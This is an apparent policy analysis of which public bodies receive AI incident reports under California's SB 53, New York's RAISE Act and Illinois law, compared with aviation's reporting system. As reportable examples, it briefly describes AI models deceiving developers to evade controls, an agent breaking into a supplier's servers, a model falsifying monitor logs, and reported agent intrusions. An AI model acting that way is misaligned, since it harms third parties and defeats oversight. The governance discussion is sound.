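# Choosing which government body should receive AI incident reports

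## What a receiver of incident reports has to do

AI incident reporting means telling a responsible organisation, usually a public body, that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had similar systems for decades. Legal reporting duties for makers of general-purpose AI (systems with many uses, such as chatbots) are newer. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted four jurisdictions that had adopted such duties by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since followed.

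A law that requires incident reports also has to name a receiver, the public body that gets them. California chose an emergency management office, New York a financial regulator, and the EU both national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. Judging these choices requires knowing roughly what a report contains and how much work it creates for the receiver.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

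The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out for it. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

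- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the OECD would call that a hazard. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents.

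Legal definitions are narrower, and they determine which incidents a receiver hears about. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's law covers some events in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If AI resembles medicine, a receiver that hears only about completed harm misses most of the evidence. In one hospital study, cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper (2025), 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm.

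Reports can come from the developer that trained the model, from an operator that built it into a product or service, from an employee of either, or from a member of the public. Developers know how the model behaves and operators see how it affects customers, but confidentiality clauses often stop them from sharing what they know. Members of the public seldom turn to the government first. In a European Commission poll about faulty consumer products, 81% of people who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider and only 10% told a government agency. Automated monitoring does not remove the need for human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

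### Six jobs

A receiver of incident reports has to give companies one obvious place to call in an emergency and some assurance that their secrets will be safe there. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the agency responsible. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies ended up with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. For AI, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), no dedicated and secure infrastructure for comprehensive reporting existed yet.

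Staff then triage the reports, sorting them by urgency and by who should deal with them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI field has no standard way of classifying incidents, so two receivers could rank the same event quite differently. Triage is also harder when a law covers more minor events, because staff must read more reports to find the urgent ones.

Some reports call for an emergency response, which means limiting harm that is still spreading. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers of the most advanced systems notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. A deadline like that achieves little if nobody at the agency is on duty or knows what they are allowed to do. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a closed session of 36 experts in December 2025,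 describes AI response plans as largely untested, in contrast with aviation and nuclear power, where emergency exercises are mandatory. (The session did not aim at consensus, so its findings are informed opinion.)

Investigation is slower work that aims to establish why the event happened. It requires activity logs, a record of recent changes to the system, and the permissions the system held at the time. The American model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and has no regulatory authority. Wei and Heim think companies cooperate with the board partly because they get access to what it learns and it cannot fine them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has argued that a similar board could look for the root causes of significant AI incidents.

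When cooperation fails, a public body may have to compel a company to hand over documents, fix a product or pay a penalty. Only an enforcer, a body with legal power over the company, can do this, and its power depends on clear rules. When the US road safety regulator's document requirements were unclear, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or argued that the defects had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

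The receiver's last job is to warn others. A flaw in one company's product may also exist in other companies' products, and those companies can act only if somebody tells them. What the receiver should tell them depends on the event. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning, but publicizing a security weakness can help attackers exploit it.

One office would probably struggle to do all of this well. A duty desk needs staff around the clock, investigations need engineers and months of work, and penalties need lawyers and a statute. American aviation splits the work between several bodies. In AI, the split so far is mostly accidental. According to The Future Society, government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, have the most technical expertise but no enforcement power, while the regulators with that power lack the expertise. Few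 formal channels connect the two.

### Learning and accountability

The six jobs serve two purposes. A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes, or it can make companies answer for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for learning, on the grounds that reports can reveal new sources of risk that no regulator thought to specify in advance. The case for accountability is more familiar and has some evidence behind it. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. Those laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

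Their own study is the most systematic attempt to work out which arrangement suits which purpose. It covers reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim describe each system along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the designers have to settle |
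|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability |
| Actors | Who submits reports and who receives them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Whether the system takes flaws, near misses or only actual harm |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who may know the reporter's identity |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

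When the law requires companies to report incidents, the receiver is usually a regulator and the purpose is accountability. Other receivers generally run non-punitive systems that aim at learning. Few systems pursue both goals, because the goals call for opposite designs. An engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Regulators may also have a reason not to want reports, since a long list of accidents can make them look bad. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both purposes may need two systems.

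Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust incident reporting, did not weigh costs against benefits, and excluded security incidents. Their study shows what established reporting systems have in common, but it does not prove that an AI incident reporting system built the same way would work.

The standard example of a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash. The investigation exposed how little safety information people in aviation shared, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it handed the reports over to NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots. The FAA reasoned that people would say more if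 their regulator never saw their names.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles reports from pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Each report form has a detachable strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy. Its staff then delete anything else that could identify the people involved, alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish what they find. The FAA may not use the reports to enforce its rules, unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA forwards those with the names still attached, sending reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA.

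People often call the arrangement immunity, but it is narrower than that. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. It will waive the fine or the licence suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA had found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
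- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA returns the dated identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps nothing that identifies the pilot. AOPA says pilots often file to get this proof.

ASRS has taken in more than two million reports, but when the US railway regulator set up a close imitation, also with NASA as the receiver, only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. A neutral receiver is evidently not enough if the industry sees little point in taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener than the railways, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in AI companies.

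### Four questions for any receiver

No receiver will suit every purpose, but four questions bring out most of what matters about a candidate:

1. Does its mandate, meaning the subjects and companies over which the law gives it authority, cover the event?
2. Can its staff understand the report?
3. What can it order anyone to do?
4. If it cannot act, who will get the report next?

Three invented reports show how the answers come apart.

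Suppose a general-purpose chatbot tells a man that he can safely double his blood thinner, and he ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. His doctor reports it. This is an incident under the OECD's definition, but it fits none of the categories in California's law, which deals with catastrophic risks, loss of control and the like. A medical regulator has staff who can see at once that the advice was dangerous, but its mandate may not cover a chatbot that nobody sells as a medical product. If so, the regulator can order nothing, and the report is useful only if the regulator passes it to a body with authority over the chatbot's maker. That body may have nobody who can judge the medicine. One bad answer could also be a fluke, and only a receiver that collects such reports from many hospitals would notice that the chatbot gives the same answer every week.

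Suppose a developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its most advanced model. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If nobody has been hurt, the theft is closer to a hazard than to an incident in the OECD's terms, because the harm depends on what the thieves do next. California's definition covers stolen weights only where the theft results in death or bodily injury, so the theft alone would not oblige the developer to report under that clause. A cybersecurity agency could understand the break-in if its mandate extends to AI developers, but it might need people who test models to judge how dangerous the stolen model is. No order to the developer will bring the weights back, but the receiver can warn other developers before the same intruders reach them, and pass the report within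 hours to whoever can pursue the thieves.

The last case involves an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own by operating software. A company has an agent test the company's own network. The agent finds a supplier's password, logs in to the supplier's servers and reads customer records before anyone stops it. This is probably an incident for the OECD, because it breached the customers' privacy. California's clause on loss of control again would not cover it, because the clause requires death or bodily injury. Both companies now have something to report, but they will tend to describe different events. The supplier sees a break-in and reports it to whichever body handles data breaches. That body can trace the route the intruder took but cannot tell why an AI system took it. Finding out why requires the agent's instructions, permissions and activity logs, which are held by the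 company that ran it. That company may see a failed test and, if it reports at all, may go to an AI regulator. Unless one receiver passes its information to the other, nobody in government will be able to order the agent switched off and also know why that is necessary.

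## California: an emergency management office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. Few state bills have addressed potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and SB 53 was the first of them to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute.

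SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest developers and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group recommended a reporting system for adverse events, a medical term for harm to patients during treatment. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. SB 53 did not create a new board, so the reports had to go to an existing office.

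### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report falls on frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). They must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, sets out the four kinds:

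- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

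A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in share value.

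Deception is the only item on the list that can oblige a developer to report before anyone has been harmed. The developer must still decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and two companies could judge the same behaviour differently. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), from the Californian news organisation CalMatters, calls the threshold a high bar. The state concluded that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another AI company, Hugging Face, fell below the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

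### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an authority within 24 hours. The developer must choose an authority that suits the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, but it need not choose Cal OES. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert, summarises the 24-hour report as if it went to Cal OES, which the statute does not require.

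Cal OES may therefore learn of an AI emergency two weeks late. Suppose a model has given someone expert help in poisoning a town's water, and a hundred people are in hospital. The developer could call the FBI on the first day, file with Cal OES on the fifteenth, and still comply with the law. A sensible company would probably call Cal OES on the first day too, but SB 53 does not require it to.

The urgent duty can also start late, because it applies only to a critical safety incident. Under the clause on weights, the theft of a model's weights counts as one only after someone has died or been injured. Until then, a developer has no duty under that clause to warn anyone, even if it expects the thieves to kill people soon.

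The report itself can be short. It needs four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning the developer's own use of it.

A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The statute does not require the logs and other records that an investigator would need. It encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES.

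Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even when no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing. They cover a period the public cannot observe, when a company is using a powerful model for its own work and may not yet have released it. They could also help staff interpret incident reports. If a developer described its monitoring as sound in March and then reported in April that a model had been evading it for months, Cal OES would know to ask about the March claim.

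### The move from the Attorney General to Cal OES

The July 2025 version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have set up the reporting mechanism, reviewed the reports, taken offenders to court and updated the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. By September, the bill had given the reporting mechanism and the review of reports to Cal OES. The Attorney General could still take offenders to court but could no longer update the definition. Instead, the Department of Technology now makes annual recommendations to the Legislature about the definition.

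Legislators changed the substance of the reporting duty over the same weeks:

| | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver of incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Access to or theft of weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
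| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to provoke it | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously hurt in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Assessments of internal-use risk | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to Cal OES |

Only the change to the casualty threshold increased reporting. Under the July wording, a developer whose model weights were stolen by intruders would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have had to report an AI agent that escaped its control and emptied a customer's bank account.

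Nobody appears to have explained publicly why the receiver changed. The September analysis lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. It does not list the change of receiver. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. The industry might well prefer to report incidents to an office that cannot sue it, but whether that influenced the change is a guess. Legislators could equally have wanted to separate the office that receives reports of mistakes from the office that prosecutes them, as American aviation does.

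The odd route for urgent reports is probably left over from the earlier arrangement. When the committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July, the receiver was a law office that nobody would expect to contain an attack, so it made sense to send urgent reports to law enforcement instead. Legislators later chose a receiver whose main business is emergencies, but they kept the rule and added public safety agencies as examples.

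### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a frontier developer submits. It may review reports from the public but does not have to. It must restrict the internal-use reports to staff who need to see them.

Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. It does not have to pass on any report, however serious. The list of recipients does not include other developers. If one company reports a flaw that its competitors' models probably share, Cal OES has no duty to warn the competitors and no express permission to send them the report. It could perhaps issue a general warning that revealed nothing sensitive, but the reporting section does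 not provide for one.

Cal OES cannot impose penalties; only the Attorney General can seek them, by bringing a civil action. National Law Review notes that private citizens cannot sue over a failure to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The reporting provisions do not let Cal OES demand logs, interview engineers, inspect a data centre or order a company to switch off a model.

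Companies report to Cal OES, but employees can take warnings to the Attorney General. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that their company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to forward what they receive but doesn't require them to.

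Suppose engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use to write code has spent two weeks falsifying the logs its monitors read. Nobody has been hurt. The company must decide whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides that it does, it has 15 days to send Cal OES a report of a few paragraphs, stating that the incident arose in internal use. A Cal OES staff member must then read the report, and can compare it with the company's latest summary of internal-use risk, ask questions the company may decline to answer, and forward the report to the Attorney General or a federal agency.

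If the company decides that the falsified logs do not qualify as a reportable incident, Cal OES receives no incident report. It might learn of the logs later from a quarterly summary, but it cannot check the company's decision. An engineer who disagrees can go to the Attorney General, so Cal OES may be the last to learn of the incident, even though it is the office that receives incident reports.

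#### Deferring to a federal system

Cal OES could change the arrangement a good deal, because it may adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to provide for any report to California.

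A developer that wants to use the federal substitute declares its intent to Cal OES. From then on, it satisfies California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

This would spare companies from reporting the same event twice, a common complaint in American cybersecurity. It would also give the Attorney General a way to enforce what might be only guidance at the federal level. But reports might go only to the federal government, so California could miss incidents at companies based in the state unless a federal agency passed the reports on to Cal OES.

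#### Secrecy

California's Public Records Act lets members of the public request documents that state agencies hold. Under SB 53, the Act does not cover incident reports, the internal-use risk assessments or employees' disclosures to the Attorney General. A journalist or rival company therefore cannot use a records request to find out what a developer told Cal OES.

There are good reasons to keep the reports confidential. An incident report may describe a weakness that other people could exploit, and a company that expects its report to be published will write as little as possible. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking how Cal OES handled a report or whether it understood it. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity,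 public safety or national security. CalMatters pointed out that the public will not learn from the summary which models pose a threat.

NASA can keep aviation reports anonymous more easily because it has so many of them. Only a few companies train models above California's computing threshold, so almost any useful detail could identify the company involved. Cal OES may end up publishing little more than the number of reports.

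### The office and its two AI posts

Cal OES is large. The Governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gives it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for a March hearing. The office passes most of this money on to others, with $2.4 billion set aside for grants and disaster funding. Emergency management services account for $271 million and 533 positions. The office coordinates local, state and federal resources during major emergencies, deals with the Federal Emergency Management Agency on the state's behalf, and oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the State Threat Assessment System. It also runs the California State Warning Center, where staff take emergency notifications day and night.

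SB 53 does not mention the warning centre. The reporting portal is on the Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports there confidentially, and developers can file their summaries of internal-use risk. The Integration Center is the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work and coordinates information sharing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of another bill, *SB 833*. It is a reasonable place for the portal because its staff should understand stolen weights or an intrusion by an agent, though a model that deceives its developer is a different sort of problem.

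The Governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up SB 53's two reporting channels. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for evacuating household pets. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs and which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53 in the first year. At the time of the hearing, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both SB 53 requests open.

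The agenda also shows that the Legislature chose Cal OES as the receiver late in the process. Budget staff normally compare such requests with the costs the Legislature estimated while considering the bill. They could not do so for Cal OES because late amendments had left its costs out of the fiscal analysis. Legislators apparently chose Cal OES without an official estimate of those costs.

Two people might be enough for now. The definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that developers may file very few reports in a year, and the office can ignore reports from the public. Staff numbers would matter more in a crisis, when whoever reads a technical report has to understand it quickly and persuade others to act on it.

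The agenda describes problems with another Cal OES technical project, the replacement of California's emergency telephone network, which dates from the 1980s. Cal OES first expected to finish by 2022 and estimated the cost at $132 million over five years. By early 2026 the completion date had slipped to 2030, and the state had spent $456.6 million since 2019, most of it on monthly service charges. Cal OES paused the transition in late 2024 after problems at the first 23 dispatch centres, including reports of lost and misrouted calls. The subcommittee's staff wrote that the office's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant challenges.

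Running a telephone network is not much like reading AI incident reports, so the comparison is of limited use. It is most relevant to the yearly summary, because the Legislature will depend on Cal OES for information about AI incidents, and the office has recently given legislators incomplete updates.

Cal OES appears to have published no count of the reports it has received. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public cannot tell whether developers have filed any reports.

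### Does an emergency office suit the job?

Much of the case for Cal OES is that it would be involved in the kinds of disaster SB 53 describes whether or not AI played a part. These include a chemical attack, a cyberattack on the power grid or an event that injures more than 50 people. Its staff already know whom to call in hospitals, fire services, utilities and federal agencies, contacts that a new AI regulator would need years to build. The office always has someone on duty and is used to acting on incomplete information.

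Cal OES had also done some AI work before SB 53. *Government Code section 11549.65* requires Cal OES to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to California's critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme that uses AI to strengthen cyber defences, and the announcement included a statement from the director of Cal OES. But analysing threats to power stations requires different knowledge from analysing a model's behaviour inside the company that made it, and Cal OES had no role in receiving reports from AI developers before 2026. Its review of the year's legislation (Cal OES, 2025) lists SB 53 just before several bills about wildfires, power lines and emergency alerts.

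Cal OES's emergency skills are useful mainly after harm has begun, and even then the statute makes poor use of them because it does not guarantee that the office receives the 24-hour report. The deception clause fits the office least well. If a model has hidden its behaviour from its developer and nobody is hurt, there is nobody to evacuate and no damage to repair. Somebody needs to work out why it happened and whether other models would do the same, which is closer to the work of an accident investigator or a model-testing institute than to disaster response.

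Another argument is that companies will be franker with an office that cannot prosecute them. Wei and Heim's findings offer some support, but California has copied only part of the aviation model. SB 53's reporting section has no equivalent of the FAA's promise not to use most reports sent to NASA for enforcement. Cal OES may forward a report with the company's name on it to the Attorney General, who can go to court over other violations of the Act. A cautious company lawyer would therefore write a report to Cal OES as if it were going to the Attorney General.

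California has given up the advantages of reporting to an enforcer without fully gaining those of reporting to a neutral body. When reports went to the Attorney General, the office reading a vague or late one could have sued the company over it. Now the emergency management office has to notice the problem and persuade another office to act. The Attorney General can still act independently, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

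*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the most detailed guidance for the officials who have to make SB 53 work. It argues that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late may leave the public exposed. By its account, SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The paper counts how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also argues that the state still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

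Scott Singer, the lead writer, also helped to write the 2025 report that the law is based on, so the assessment comes partly from supporters of the idea. One member of the writing group has since moved to Anthropic and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, both of which develop frontier models. Another member, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, which suggests that the office can attract people who know the subject.

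Cal OES's weak point is checking the reports it receives. Its officials cannot demand more than the four required items, and they have little to check those against except the developer's own summaries. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, a lead author of the 2025 report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies responsible for it and on their resources. His group had found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents, so Cal OES cannot assume that companies will volunteer information the law doesn't require.

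Cal OES's workload may soon grow. In November 2026 the Governor released recommendations to widen incident reporting and let the state order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency had consulted Cal OES on the recommendations. The request for two posts at Cal OES predates them.

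## New York and Illinois: a financial regulator and a shared receiver

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but chose different bodies to receive the reports. From 1 January 2027, New York will require frontier developers to report incidents to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Illinois will require them to report to two bodies: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the state's Attorney General. Both states give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

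### New York's office inside a bank regulator

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

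The June version gave the main roles to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the Attorney General. Large developers would have had to show both offices their unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. They would also have had to report "safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, including events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Hochul thought the bill's obligations were too broad and vague. Her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, announced a new office to receive the reports. The amendment created that office and adopted California's narrower definition of an incident.

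The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) puts the office under the superintendent of the Department of Financial Services (DFS). The state has named the office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

#### What starts the clock

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which will usually be earlier. Without the second starting point, a company could spend a month on an internal inquiry before the 72 hours began. But because the statute joins the two with "or", a developer might argue that it can choose the later one. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

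New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for urgent incidents, and neither state requires developers to send that report to its main receiver. According to Wiley's alert, a developer that has warned the police must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours. DIGIT should therefore hear of an emergency within about three days, while Cal OES might not hear for two weeks.

The report must contain the same four items as California's, so the first report can contain just as little detail. DIGIT can ask for more later, however, because the Act lets it make rules and consider extra reporting requirements, including for information about what happens after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could, for example, require a second report a month later that explains the cause and includes the relevant logs. It might also try to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt, though a developer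 could object that the legislature chose a narrower definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out that Cal OES has no such general rulemaking power.

#### Passing reports on

DIGIT may send incident reports, and the developers' summaries of risk from internal use, to other governmental entities. The statute lists factors it may weigh, such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger. DIGIT must consider sending reports to the Attorney General where appropriate, but it can decide not to. "Governmental entities" is broader than California's list of recipients and seems to cover agencies in other states. It does not cover other AI companies, so New York has no better way than California to warn a competitor whose model may have the same flaw.

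DIGIT may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of New York's, but they must then send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it. This also addresses a weakness in California's arrangement, which allows a similar substitution without requiring copies.

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals, observations on the safety of frontier models and any changes it recommends to the Act.

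#### Registration, fees and penalties

Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT. The statement names the company's significant owners and three contacts for officials. In an emergency, staff can call these contacts instead of looking for someone at the company who is allowed to talk to them. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information changes.

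The same companies pay proportionate shares of the office's running costs. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

DIGIT cannot fine anyone for failing to report an incident. Its penalties cover only registration and fees, although the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement from one of the Act's sponsors, describes it as an office created to enforce the law. Only the Attorney General can go to court to seek a penalty for failing to report, and the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers.

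### What a bank supervisor brings

DFS at first seems a stranger choice than Cal OES, because nothing in the definition of a critical safety incident concerns banks, and a model that deceives its developer is not a specifically financial problem. The Act gives DFS the mandate it would otherwise lack, so the choice has to rest on what the department already knows how to do.

DFS has experience supervising companies that don't want to be supervised. Bank supervisors examine a bank's records, question its managers and ask for changes while the bank is still sound. Banks and insurers already report cyber incidents to DFS, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience should help with incidents such as stolen model weights or an AI agent breaking into another company's network. DFS is also used to charging an industry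 for its own supervision, so DIGIT need not compete with wildfires and flood defences for money.

The RAISE Act gives DIGIT only some of a bank supervisor's powers, though. It does not authorize DIGIT to examine a developer, enter its offices or demand its logs. Staff who are used to getting files from banks will have to rely on AI companies to hand them over voluntarily, unless DIGIT makes a rule requiring information after incidents and that rule survives a legal challenge. Relying on fees is also more awkward with a handful of payers than with a whole banking industry, because each company will notice what an extra engineer at DIGIT costs it.

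DFS's larger gap is technical knowledge. When Hochul signed the Act, DFS's acting superintendent pointed to the department's rules on the responsible use of AI by financial companies, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Checking how an insurer uses a model to set prices is quite different from working out why a frontier model hid its behaviour from its monitors. DFS also has no obvious role in responding to a chemical attack or a power failure, and would have to call the agencies that do.

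#### Setting up before January

Hochul brought together DFS, the state's information technology office and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services to prepare for the law, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* from local radio station WRFA. The emergency officials who had a formal role in the June 2025 bill are therefore still involved, though the amended Act does not mention them.

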